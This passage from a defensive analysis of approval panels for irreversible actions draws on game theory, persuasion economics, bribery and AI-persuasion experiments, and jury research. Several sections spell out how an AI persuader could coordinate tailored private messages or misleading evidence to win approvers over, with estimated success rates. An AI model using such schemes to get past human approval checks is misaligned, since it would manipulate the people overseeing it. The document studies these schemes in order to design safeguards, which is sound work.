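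Benhamouda and colleagues assume a similar attacker, whose "corruption budget" is the largest share of participants it can control at any one time. When the attacker gives up control of a participant, that participant recovers by issuing a new key. At the start of each period, the old committee divides the secret into new pieces for a new committee and erases its own pieces. Pieces from different periods cannot be combined, so an attacker cannot assemble the secret by compromising a few members of each committee in turn.

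Approvals can work in the same way if they expire. If a signature lasts indefinitely, an attacker could obtain one in March, another in June and a third in September, without having three compromised officers at once. An agency can prevent this by setting a time limit, like the one in Schrock's draft, and by discarding signatures when the panel changes. This also helps against persuasion if the persuaded officer's conviction fades or a colleague talks them out of it.

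Recovery is the weakest part of the analogy. An engineer can wipe a machine and reinstall its software from a clean copy, but nobody can restore an officer's earlier beliefs. A persuaded officer who leaves the panel keeps the new beliefs and may pass them on to the replacement. The assumed limit on the attacker's budget is also less realistic, because a persuader can work on one officer without abandoning another.

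### The FlipIt game

Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues' *FlipIt* (2013) describes a mathematical game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a password or a computer. The attacker moves by compromising the resource, and the defender moves by replacing or repairing it. Either can take control at any time at a fixed cost, but neither can see who is in control until they move. Each player's score is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moving. For an approval panel, the resource could be one seat, and the defender would move by replacing the officer.

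Suppose both sides move at regular intervals, starting at random times. If the defender moves α times a year and the attacker β times, the defender controls the resource for a share

- 1 − β/(2α) of the time if the defender moves at least as often as the attacker
- α/(2β) of the time if the attacker moves more often

*BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) uses the same formulas in an extension of the game that adds insiders. If an attacker compromises the seat once a year, the attacker holds it 12.5 percent of the time when the agency replaces the officer every three months, and 75 percent of the time when the agency does so every 24 months.

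A defender can make the attacker give up by replacing officers at intervals shorter than twice the time the attacker must control an officer to break even. For example, if the attacker needs six months of control to break even, replacing officers more than once a year makes the attack unprofitable. If an AI system reduces that to one day, the agency would have to replace officers more than once every two days.

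Van Dijk and colleagues advise defenders to make their own moves much cheaper than the attacker's, as companies can do by running software on virtual machines that are easy to rebuild. Cheap persuasion reverses this advantage, since training a new approver may take months while a persuasive conversation may take less than an hour. When both sides move at regular intervals and play their best strategies, the side with the higher cost per move ends up with a net benefit of zero. An agency in that position would spend as much on replacing approvers as it gained from having uncompromised ones.

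The basic game models a single seat and rewards players for keeping control of it, so it suits a stolen password better than a single irreversible approval. *FlipThem* extends the game to several resources. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes two versions, one in which a player must take every resource, as with a panel that must be unanimous, and one in which any single resource is enough. A later extension uses a threshold, like a rule requiring two of three approvals.

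Jiao and colleagues add insiders who are corrupt (paid by the attacker), malicious (stealing for personal gain) or inadvertent (unaware of doing harm). A persuaded approver does not quite fit any of these types.

The timing of replacements matters as well as their frequency. If the defender replaces approvers at regular intervals and the attacker can learn when the last replacement happened, the attacker can target the new approvers right after each change and keep control most of the time. For example, if an agency changes its approvers every January, an attacker who wins over the new officers in their first week can use them for nearly a year.

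If the defender instead moves at random times, with the same chance of a move at every moment, knowing when the last move happened does not help the attacker predict the next. In experiments, van Dijk and colleagues found that defenders did better still by waiting a fixed time after each move before starting the random delay. An agency could do the same by guaranteeing every approver a month in the job and then drawing the departure date by lot.

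## Economic models of bribing and persuading a committee

The probability models took each approver's chance of being misled as given. Economists instead ask how a briber or persuader would act when approvers weigh their own interests and try to predict how their colleagues will vote.

### A bribe for the decisive vote

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that a briber can sometimes buy a committee's decision for almost nothing. Suppose three approvers decide by majority, and each would lose 10 if a harmful proposal passed. The briber promises each approver 11 for a yes vote if the proposal would have failed without it, and 1 for any other yes vote.

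| How the other two vote | Result of voting yes | Result of voting no |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 1 | 0 |
| One yes, one no | 11 − 10 = 1 | 0 |
| Both yes | 1 − 10 = −9 | −10 |

Voting yes is better by 1 in every row, so all three approvers vote yes. No single vote can then change the outcome, and the briber pays only 3 for a decision that costs the approvers 30. Discussing the vote beforehand does not prevent this, because each approver still gains by voting yes whatever the others have promised.

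The trick works with any threshold short of unanimity. If all three must agree, every vote for a successful proposal is decisive, so the briber has to pay 33.

This scheme also requires the briber to see how each person voted. Under a secret ballot, the briber can base payments only on the result. To win a majority, the briber must then promise two approvers 11 each if the proposal passes, which raises the price from 3 to 22. Secrecy does not raise the price when the vote must be unanimous, because if the proposal passes, the briber knows that everyone voted yes.

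Dal Bó also considers a committee that can switch to unanimity after hearing the briber's offers. If any one member can demand the switch, the briber must again compensate all three. If the switch needs everyone's support, the briber can block it by compensating one member, at a cost of about 11. However, letting any member demand unanimity also lets any member block a good proposal.

### What a secret ballot hides

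A secret ballot hides votes from both the briber and the public. Suppose approvers suffer a personal penalty, such as losing their posts, when the public sees them vote for a harmful proposal. With open voting and a penalty of 5, the briber can buy all three votes for about 15. With a secret ballot, the public cannot tell who voted yes, so Dal Bó assumes the public punishes the whole committee. The briber must then compensate two approvers for both the penalty and the harm, at a cost of about 30.

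When the penalty is more than 20, which is twice the harm to each approver, bribing the committee costs the same under open and secret voting. Open voting then has the advantage that the public can remove the members who voted yes and keep the others.

Secret ballots also have weaknesses as a defense against bribery. *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot* (Morgan and Vardy, 2012) finds that under a secret ballot, a briber would pay lukewarm opponents to stay at home, and that more people may vote against their own preferences than under an open ballot. An approval panel can prevent bribed absences by counting an absence as a refusal. *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?* (Ascencio and Chang, 2024) argues that offering a bribe can itself make voters doubt that their ballots are secret.

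*On the Buyability of Voting Bodies* (Vardy and Morgan, 2007) finds that a larger voting body is harder for a single briber to buy, but can be easier to buy when rival groups are bidding. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019) finds that the most expensive committees to buy require a large majority and have diverse members.

A secret ballot gives little direct protection against persuasion, because a persuader pays no one and so doesn't need to check how anyone voted. The reasoning about decisive votes applies better to persuasion. When two of three approvals are enough, a persuader can tell each officer that the other two have already agreed, so refusing would only cause friction. That argument fails when all three must approve, because one refusal can then stop the action.

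### Evidence designed to persuade

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) ask when one person can change another's action by choosing what evidence the other sees. In the standard model, the persuader chooses which test to run but cannot falsify the result. The listener knows how the test works and updates rationally on the result.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 requests are beneficial and 70 are harmful, and that an officer approves a request only if it is at least 50 percent likely to be beneficial. These numbers come from *Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020). An officer with no evidence about individual requests refuses them all, while one with a perfect test approves the 30 beneficial ones.

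A persuader who wants as many approvals as possible would choose a worse test that passes all 30 beneficial requests and 30 of the harmful ones. A request that passes is then exactly 50 percent likely to be beneficial, so the officer approves all 60, including the 30 harmful ones. This happens even though the officer fully understands the test and nobody lies about the results.

A stricter officer is much harder to exploit. If a share p of requests is beneficial and the officer demands a probability of at least t, the persuader can win approval for a share p/t. If p is 30 percent, an officer who demands 90 percent would approve about 33 requests in 100, three of them harmful. An officer who demands 99 percent would approve about three harmful requests in 1,000. For irreversible actions, a high standard of proof is therefore a strong defense against a persuader who can choose the evidence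 but not falsify it.

### Public evidence and the threshold

*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) extends the idea to a committee whose members all see the same evidence. In its example, a proposal would give one of three voters a gain of 1.1 and each of the other two a loss of 1. Nobody knows which voter would gain, and all three are equally likely to. Each voter therefore expects to lose 0.3, and all three would reject the proposal.

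The persuader commissions a study that identifies one of the two losers and reveals nothing else. If it identifies C, A and B each have an even chance of being the winner, so each expects to gain 0.05, and they outvote C. Since there is always a loser to identify, the proposal always passes, and all three voters are worse off on average than if they had ignored the study and rejected the proposal. Under unanimity, no evidence could get this proposal passed, because the three expected gains always add up to −0.9 and at least one voter must therefore expect a loss.

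More generally, Alonso and Câmara prove that under unanimity a persuader's evidence never leaves any member worse off, on average, than having no evidence. If only k members must agree, at most k − 1 of them can benefit. The others may be worse off, even if all members would agree on the right decision if they knew the facts. A higher threshold helps partly because it forces the persuader to provide better evidence. Ghosh, Postl and Roy (2017) find in *Optimal size of majoritarian committees under persuasion* that when committees decide by majority without discussion, a biased expert typically does more damage to larger ones.

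Members could do better still by agreeing to refuse any request that comes without a complete investigation. Alonso and Câmara doubt that a committee would keep to this agreement, because a majority would want to approve a request after seeing a nearly complete investigation. An agency might solve this problem by imposing the rule on its approvers and not letting them waive it.

### Private messages to each approver

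Suppose now that the persuader can send each officer a separate report. The panel has three members, two of whom must approve, and the other numbers are as before. Kerman and colleagues describe the following scheme:

- For the 30 beneficial requests, all three officers receive a favorable report.
- For 45 of the harmful requests, two officers picked at random receive a favorable report and the third receives an unfavorable one.
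- For the other 25 harmful requests, all three receive an unfavorable report.

Each officer sees a favorable report for 30 beneficial requests and 30 harmful ones, so a favorable report still barely justifies approval. But the panel now approves 75 requests in 100, compared with 60 when the evidence is public.

Private reports help the persuader by wasting fewer misleading reports. Rational officers will tolerate at most 30 misleading reports each, or 90 in all. Public evidence misleads all three officers at once, although two votes are enough, so the persuader can get only 30 harmful requests through. With private reports, the persuader can mislead just two officers per request and get 45 through. When all three officers must agree, each harmful request requires three misleading reports, so private reports give no advantage.

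The result is different if each officer receives an independent test with the same error rate. The misleading results then fall at random, and many reach only one officer. These are the shares of all requests approved when each officer simply follows the report received:

| Evidence | Two of three must agree | All three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| One public test | 60% | 60% |
| Three independent tests, one for each officer | 58% | 36% |
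| Coordinated private reports | 75% | 60% |

This helps explain why Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, finds, in apparent contradiction to other papers, that private persuasion is never better for the persuader than public persuasion, and sometimes worse. In Wang's model, each listener gets a separate draw from the same test, so the persuader cannot coordinate who is misled when.

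The best scheme also depends on what the persuader gains from each extra person. Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, study a seller who sends private messages to people deciding individually whether to adopt a product. They distinguish between sellers who gain more from another adopter when many people have already adopted and sellers who gain less. A persuader facing a unanimous panel is an extreme case of the first kind, since each signature is worth nothing unless all the others have signed. Such a persuader gains by misleading everyone on the same occasions, as a public message does.

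### Approvers who think about one another

An officer who thought carefully about the 75 percent scheme would not follow a favorable report. When a request is beneficial, all three officers receive favorable reports, so no single vote is decisive. An officer with a favorable report therefore casts the deciding vote only when the request is harmful, and so should refuse. Economists call this the swing voter's curse. Kerman and colleagues show that if each officer's best choice must be to follow the reports, the persuader's best scheme is one in which no vote is ever decisive. With three officers, that brings approvals back down to 60 percent.

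Such reasoning can also help the persuader. Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, construct a scheme for two approvers, either of whom can approve a project alone. The scheme nearly always recommends approval to both, whether the project is good or bad, and then neither vote is decisive. Rarely, and mostly when the project is good, it recommends approval to only one. An approver who is told to approve reasons that their vote matters only in those rare cases, when the project is probably good, and so approves. With schemes of this kind, the persuader can get almost every project approved whenever the threshold is below unanimity.

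Bardhi and Guo find that under unanimity, it makes no difference whether the recommendations are public or private, and adding approvers never helps the persuader. But approvers who rely on one another can lose the benefit of separate evidence. If they all care about the same fact, the persuader only has to convince the most demanding one. The others will sign without any evidence, because their signatures matter only if that colleague has agreed. In the table's example, this would raise the approval rate from 36 percent, under three independent tests, to 60 percent.

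An agency can discourage such rubber-stamping by telling officers to judge each request as if theirs were the only signature. It can also have them assess unrelated aspects of the request. If the persuader must supply separate evidence on each aspect, officers learn nothing about their own aspect from another officer's approval. With the same numbers for each aspect, all three officers would approve only 22 percent of the time. Bardhi and Guo also find that limiting each approver's evidence to that person's own aspect keeps the persuader from guaranteeing approval when fewer approvals are required.

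Personal responsibility for a yes vote can also limit private persuasion. *Pivotal Persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) models a majority vote in which voting for the persuader's option carries a personal penalty. Private messages still raise the chance of approval, but they cannot guarantee it if no voter, deciding alone, would have chosen that option without being persuaded.

### Large electorates

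The problem persists in large groups. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, study elections in which every voter already has a little private information. Without a persuader, a large electorate almost always chooses what it would have chosen if fully informed. Adding public messages or independent private ones does not change this. But coordinated private messages can produce any outcome in at least one equilibrium, meaning a pattern of voting in which no voter would gain by changing strategy alone.

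In one scheme, the persuader usually sends everyone a true message. Occasionally, nearly everyone receives an empty message and a few people receive a false one. Voters know that their votes matter only if the election is close, and in this equilibrium a close election is a sign that the persuader sent false messages. Someone who receives a message favoring one option therefore votes for the other. Since the messages are usually true, most people usually vote the wrong way.

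Heese and Lauermann calculate that a similar scheme could get 11 voters to elect the persuader's choice 93 percent of the time. With 199 voters, persuasion still works almost every time when 40 percent take their messages at face value. Few real approvers would reason in such a roundabout way, so the result is stronger evidence that size alone does not make a group safe than that this attack would work.

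### Separate sources or a single persuader

Separating approvers reduces shared error when no single persuader coordinates their evidence, especially if they must be unanimous and each judges as if alone. But it helps a persuader who controls what each approver sees, if approval doesn't have to be unanimous and the approvers don't compare what they were told. Kerman and colleagues point out that social media has made private communication easy. An AI system that talks to every approver could likewise coordinate what it tells each of them.

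Comparing reports would defeat the 75 percent scheme. Every harmful request produces at least one unfavorable report, so the three officers together would identify all the harmful requests and approve only the 30 beneficial ones. A persuader who expected this would go back to giving everyone the same evidence and win 60 approvals. Officers could form their own opinions first and then exchange the messages and documents they had received. Exchanging only conclusions would let one persuaded officer sway the others without exposing the differences between their reports.

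### Credulous approvers, hidden schemes and rival persuaders

Rational updating limits persuaders in these models because officers stop believing favorable reports if they are too common. An officer who took every favorable report as proof would approve all 100 requests if the persuader sent one for each. Therefore, 60 percent is not an upper limit for real panels.

The models also usually assume that the persuader has committed to an evidence scheme that everyone knows. Without that commitment, a persuader would be tempted to report a pass whatever the test found. Alert officers would then ignore the reports and refuse everything, while officers who wrongly trusted the scheme could approve everything. Heese and Lauermann show that in a large electorate, even a slight chance that the persuader is committed can be enough for persuasion to work. Because a known scheme can make a persuader more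 effective with careful listeners, requiring disclosure of how a test works is a weaker safeguard than requiring a good test.

A rival can help, though less than one might expect. Dal Bó notes that buying a committee is no longer free once a second briber is active, but that even a small cost of entry may keep the second briber away. In persuasion, the rival might be a critic who exposes half of all harmful requests before a single officer decides, leaving 35 harmful requests unexposed out of 100 requests in total. If the officer takes the critic's silence as reassuring, the persuader can switch to a weaker test that passes 30 of those 35. The officer still approves 60 requests, 30 of them harmful, the same as without a critic. The critic here would have to expose more than four in seven harmful requests before the number approved began to fall. If the officer instead insisted on a test good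 enough to justify approval without the critic, only 15 harmful requests would get through.

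## Laboratory experiments on AI persuasion, staff rotation and private judgement

The models so far have used invented figures for how often an appeal succeeds, but laboratory experiments provide some measured ones. The experiments also test whether rotation and private judgment work on real people, though mostly students and online volunteers.

### AI systems against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. They did not know which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

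The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders. They ran a tournament with 1,154 entrants and kept roughly the top tenth. They hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. They also hired 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

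| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The last row compares them only with the AI systems in the same experiment. By that comparison, they had trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

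For an approval panel, whether someone moves from no to yes matters more than a shift of a few points. Of the participants who began opposed to a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader. If three officers all started out opposed to a request and switched independently at these rates, an AI system would win over all three 11 percent of the time, and a human persuader 1 to 4 percent of the time. If two approvals were enough, the AI system would succeed 47 percent of the time.

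Real officers would probably switch less often. The participants were members of the public discussing policy, and changing a rating had no consequences for them. An officer deciding whether to erase an archive has a file to check and training in what to look for. However, the AI's lead over human persuaders was only modestly smaller among participants who knew more about the topic, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among less-informed participants.

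The fourth experiment measured an action by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI system increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser, although the canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. Giving away up to £1 is still very different from approving something irreversible.

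An experiment with right and wrong answers comes closer to an approver's task. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people to answer two-choice quiz questions correctly. A persuader, either a paid human or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Participants chose the wrong answer 46 percent of the time when the AI argued for it, and 35 percent of the time when a human did. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the persuaders' influence was smaller than these percentages. But the AI's misleading arguments lowered accuracy compared with people who took the quiz alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, much weaker than current ones.

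### Holding the AI to human speed

The debaters in Hackenburg's experiments wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to reply. The AI systems wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. In one condition, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points (95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

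The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with only 75 percent for the number of accurate claims. Participants were poor at noticing false claims, since the share they heard was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had lied.

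These results suggest that channel restriction should limit both which sources approvers use and how much each source can tell them at a time. An agency could replace open-ended chat about a request with one short written case and give officers time to check each claim. It could apply the same limits to an AI assistant when an officer asks about a pending request.

This would weaken an AI persuader, but the restricted AI kept about 70 percent of its effect and was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater. The researchers changed length and speed together, so they cannot tell which mattered more. They also did not vary the number of claims by itself, so they cannot tell whether extra claims persuade people or merely accompany something else that does. An attacker with several weeks could also hold more conversations and deliver the same material slowly.

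A waiting period might help too. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the AI's influence fades at a constant rate and most participants were surveyed again after ten months, that rate is about 0.19 a month. In the earlier model of influence that reaches officers whether or not they are in post, an attacker who wins over people at a rate of 5 percent a month would then hold about a fifth of the pool, or about 70 percent at ten times that rate.

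That is a rough estimate, because an average rating can fall without any particular person changing sides again. The researchers also took no measurements between the first day and the fifth month, so an agency cannot tell from this study whether a two-week wait would be enough. They did not test whether repeated conversations prolong the effect.

### Bribes between strangers

Officials hide bribes, so governments have trouble measuring whether rotation reduces them. When the German federal government decided to rotate staff in sensitive posts, *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea with a game. Half the players were firms and half were officials, though the instructions did not mention bribery. In each of 30 rounds, a firm could offer an official up to 9 talers, the game's currency, after paying a fee of 2. If the official accepted, the experimenters tripled the bribe. To represent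 the risk of discovery, they also ran a lottery with a 0.3 percent chance of disqualifying both players and wiping out their earnings.

The official then either decided honestly or did the firm a favor that cost each of the other 16 players 3 talers. These were the payoffs for the pair:

| | Official decides honestly | Official does the favor |
|---|---|---|
| No bribe | Firm 36, official 36 | Firm 56, official 30 |
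| Accepted bribe of 6 | Firm 28, official 54 | Firm 48, official 48 |

After accepting the bribe, the official earns 6 talers more by deciding honestly than by favoring the firm. A firm that expects this has no reason to pay. But if the same two people meet every round, the firm can stop paying an official who takes the bribe and decides honestly, and both can earn more by cooperating.

Abbink compared fixed pairs, from an earlier experiment, with pairs that changed at random every round. With changing pairs, the average bribe fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of rounds in which officials did the harmful favor fell by two thirds, from 43.3 to 14.3 percent. Favors fell further than bribes because officials who were offered money also became less likely to do the favor.

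Real rotation would be less thorough than the experiment's, because few offices could assign a new official to every case and a firm might recognize an official who came back. In the experiment, a firm met any one official in about a third of the rounds, but neither could tell when they had met before. Abbink also left out the drawbacks of rotation, such as extra training and lost familiarity with the work.

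Later experiments mostly agree on how staff rotation affects officials but differ on how it affects bribers. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries returned favors less often when dealing with strangers. German players acting as firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes, but the reduction among Chinese players was not statistically significant.

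Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning the favor if they took a bribe. This commitment should make rotation matter less, because the firm no longer has to trust the official to deliver. As many firms offered bribes with rotation as without it, but rotated officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer distorted decisions. Long relationships therefore seem to support bribery in other ways besides enforcing the bargain.

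However, *Staff Rotation as the Anti-corruption Tool* (2014) modified Abbink's game and found more bribery with rotation than without it. The time between rotations made no difference. The laboratory evidence that rotation reduces bribery is therefore good but not entirely consistent.

### A persuaded official needs no partner

Even if rotation eliminated bribery, that would be little evidence that it protects against persuasion. Rotation works in Abbink's game by breaking up a repeated exchange, and a persuaded official is not exchanging anything. In Hackenburg's experiments, a single conversation of about 15 minutes, with no earlier contact, was enough to persuade participants.

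Rotation might still interrupt slow persuasion that depends on a growing relationship. It could also mean that someone new reads a persuaded officer's old files, much as banks make staff hand over their work in the hope of uncovering fraud. The bribery experiments could not test either benefit because they involved no conversations or old files.

There is also some evidence that frequent rotation could make persuasion easier. Liu and colleagues found that the AI became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not. They attribute the decline to participants discovering that the AI was unreliable. An officer who has caught an assistant in several errors may be harder to mislead than a replacement who has never used it. An agency could preserve some of this experience by having departing officers leave a record of the misleading claims they found, but their replacements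 may learn less from reading it than from being misled themselves.

Adding a second official does not reliably prevent bribery either. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) reports another experiment in China and Germany, which compared decisions by individuals and by groups. Groups were more corrupt, both when offering bribes and when receiving them. This result may not apply to a panel whose members each sign separately, because people who must reach a common decision can talk one another out of their scruples.

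### Answering before hearing from colleagues

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people learn what others think. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle, answered every question five times and earned money for being close to the correct answer. Depending on the question, students saw no one else's answers, the group's average after each round, or everyone's individual answers.

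Students who saw the others' answers gave more similar answers and became more confident, but the groups became hardly more accurate. The true answer also tended to end up near the edge of the group's range, so an outsider who took the agreement as a sign of reliability would have been misled.

A formula that Lorenz and colleagues cite helps explain why agreement can be costly. If a group's answer is the average of its members' answers, then

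group error = average individual error − diversity

where errors are squared distances from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance from the group's own answer. Suppose three officers estimate how many files an erasure would destroy, and the truth is 100. If they answer 70, 100 and 130, the average individual error is 600, the diversity is also 600, and the group is exactly right. If they then talk and all settle on 90, the average individual error falls to 100. But the diversity is now zero, so the group's error has risen from 0 to 100.

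Private judgment has a clearer advantage on a panel that must be unanimous than it has in estimation, because approvals do not average out and a single refusal blocks the request. If all three officers privately favor a harmful request, learning that their colleagues agree will not change their minds. If one of them opposes it, revealing the others' votes can only put pressure on the dissenter. Exchanging verdicts alone therefore cannot make such a panel safer, though exchanging reasons and documents still can.

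Voting in turn is riskier still. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2020), people chose between two answers one after another. Seeing how many earlier voters had picked each answer made individual votes more accurate on average, but majorities were wrong more often. People with a wrong first impression often corrected it by following the crowd, but when the first few voters were wrong, later ones followed them too.

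Frey and van de Rijt report that independent voters did better than voters who saw the count in every session but one, which was a tie. In one session, the majority of independent voters was correct on 24 of 25 questions, compared with 17 for voters who saw the count. In a second experiment, with people voting online in sequences of 100, early mistakes on easy questions eventually disappeared, but on difficult questions a wrong early majority persisted to the end.

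This is a reason to doubt the recommendation in Schrock's draft that later approvers see earlier decisions. Suppose each of three officers, deciding alone, would approve a harmful request one time in ten, and each earlier approval an officer sees doubles that chance. The probability that all three approve then rises from 0.1 to 0.8 percent (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4). An agency could keep the draft's protection against a dishonest coordinator by revealing all the decisions and documents once everyone has answered.

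### Who influences whom

Influence among colleagues can also improve a group's answer. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017), participants first answered alone. Some then revised their answers in a decentralized network, where everyone saw the answers of the same number of people, and others did so in a centralized network, where one member had far more influence than the rest. A control group revised its answers without seeing anyone else's.

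Decentralized groups became more accurate after seeing one another's answers. People whose first answers were further off tended to revise them more, which pulled the group toward its better-informed members. Becker (2018) explains in a dissertation that the accuracy of centralized groups depended on whether the central person happened to be right.

An AI assistant that every officer consults occupies that central position, as does a senior officer whose opinion everyone hears first. Officers avoid both problems if they first answer alone, without having consulted the assistant, and then hear from one another on equal terms.

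Equal influence does not guarantee improvement. The students in Zurich also influenced one another equally, and their groups gained little. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people to resolve such conflicting results. They found that the effect of a network's structure depends on how the members' first answers are distributed, so the same discussion can help one panel and mislead another.

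### Errors that officers already share

Private first answers keep officers from copying one another's mistakes, but they don't correct the mistakes officers already make. The Zurich students gave their first answers alone, and the median was too low on all six questions. The gap was under 1 percent on one question, but for the number of assaults in Switzerland in 2006, the median was 4,000 and the true figure was 9,272. Like the programmers at two universities who made the same geometrical mistakes, the students made similar errors without any contact.

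Discussion can make a shared error look more convincing. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* notes that when a crowd starts out biased, its members' answers cluster more tightly around the biased value once they see what others think. The paper's proposed remedy takes into account how strongly each person resists social influence. That remedy would be risky on an approval panel that an attacker has reached, because the officer who most resists colleagues' influence may be one the attacker has persuaded.

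Confident errors are particularly hard to correct. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* tested a version of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see others' answers and revise their own. Groups did badly on tricky questions, meaning those that people tend to answer confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning came from participants who had said they were undecided. An agency could therefore let officers record "undecided" in the first round, and count it as a refusal if it remains at the end. But a skilled persuader tries to make officers confident in the wrong answer, which would make an ordinary request tricky in the same sense.

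The timing of the first answer therefore matters as much as its privacy. Hackenburg's experiments could measure the AI's influence because participants had rated each proposal before the conversation. An agency could likewise have officers write down a provisional decision, with reasons, from the original records alone before the requester, a colleague or an AI assistant argued the case. If an officer switched from refusal to approval, a reviewer could examine the arguments the officer had heard in between. This check would miss influence from months earlier that had already shaped the provisional decision, as news coverage can shape a juror's first vote.

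## Experiments and court records on juries exposed to publicity

Jurors are closer to approvers than most of the people in the laboratory experiments, who had no official duty. A court draws jurors by lot from a pool, tells them to decide on the evidence alone and usually requires them to be unanimous, so one person can prevent a conviction. When a case is widely publicized, much of the pool may have heard one side of the story before the court draws anyone. Psychologists have studied juries in this position since the 1960s, and probably know more about them than about any other panel drawn from a pool already exposed to outside influence.

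Publicity gives everyone much the same message, while an AI system can tailor its arguments to each person. Publicity is therefore more like a misleading broadcast or a shared briefing than a private conversation. It also differs from AI persuasion in that most reporters are not trying to sway a jury.

### How courts respond to pretrial publicity

Pretrial publicity is media coverage of a case before it reaches court, including discussion on social media. It can contain things the jury will never hear at the trial, such as a confession that the judge has ruled inadmissible. American courts have several remedies:

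- **Voir dire** is the questioning of prospective jurors. The judge can remove any number of them for cause, meaning a stated reason to doubt their impartiality. Each side can also remove a limited number without giving a reason.
- **Change of venue** moves the trial to another place, where the court draws its jury from a different population.
- **Continuance** postpones the trial in the hope that people will forget the coverage.
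- **Instructions** from the judge tell jurors to ignore what they have read or heard elsewhere.
- **Sequestration** isolates the jurors from news and outside contacts, either for the whole trial or only while they deliberate.

Change of venue is a form of approver diversity because it draws jurors from people the publicity has reached less. Sequestration is the strictest form of channel restriction.

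### How much publicity changes verdicts

A meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues (1999) combined 44 tests with 5,755 participants and found an average correlation of 0.16 between negative publicity and judging the defendant guilty. The Jury Expert (2014), a magazine for trial lawyers, recommends it as a review of this research. Locatelli, Fulero and Kluwe (2011) drew on 99 studies and found an average correlation of 0.32 for opinions before the trial and 0.16 for opinions after it.

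If half the jurors had seen the publicity and half of all jurors voted guilty, a correlation of 0.32 would mean 66 percent of the exposed jurors voted guilty and 34 percent of the others did. With a correlation of 0.16, the figures would be 58 and 42 percent. Hearing the evidence therefore seems to reduce the effect by about half.

The remaining effect matters more when several people have seen the same coverage. If three jurors judge independently, coverage that raises each one's chance of voting guilty from 42 to 58 percent raises the chance that all three do so from 7 to 20 percent.

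Results vary considerably between studies. Locatelli and colleagues estimated that the true correlation after a trial could range from −0.22 to 0.55, depending on the case and the method. Effects were larger in homicide cases and when the evidence was neither strong nor weak, and smaller when researchers presented the trial more realistically. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a master's thesis that combined 98 effects, found that effect size also depended on whether the case was real and whether researchers measured individual jurors or whole juries. Publicity favoring a defendant reduced perceptions of guilt.

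Records of real trials give weaker and less consistent results. Bruschke and Loges searched a news database for articles about defendants in federal murder and robbery cases, and found that the amount of coverage generally made no difference to the outcome. Devine and colleagues (2009) asked judges in Indiana whether their cases had received significant publicity. They found an effect on verdicts, but when they sorted the cases by strength of evidence, the effect was significant only when the evidence was moderately strong. The article counts did not record whether the coverage was hostile, which may explain part of the difference. Judges in real cases may also have used remedies that reduced the effect.

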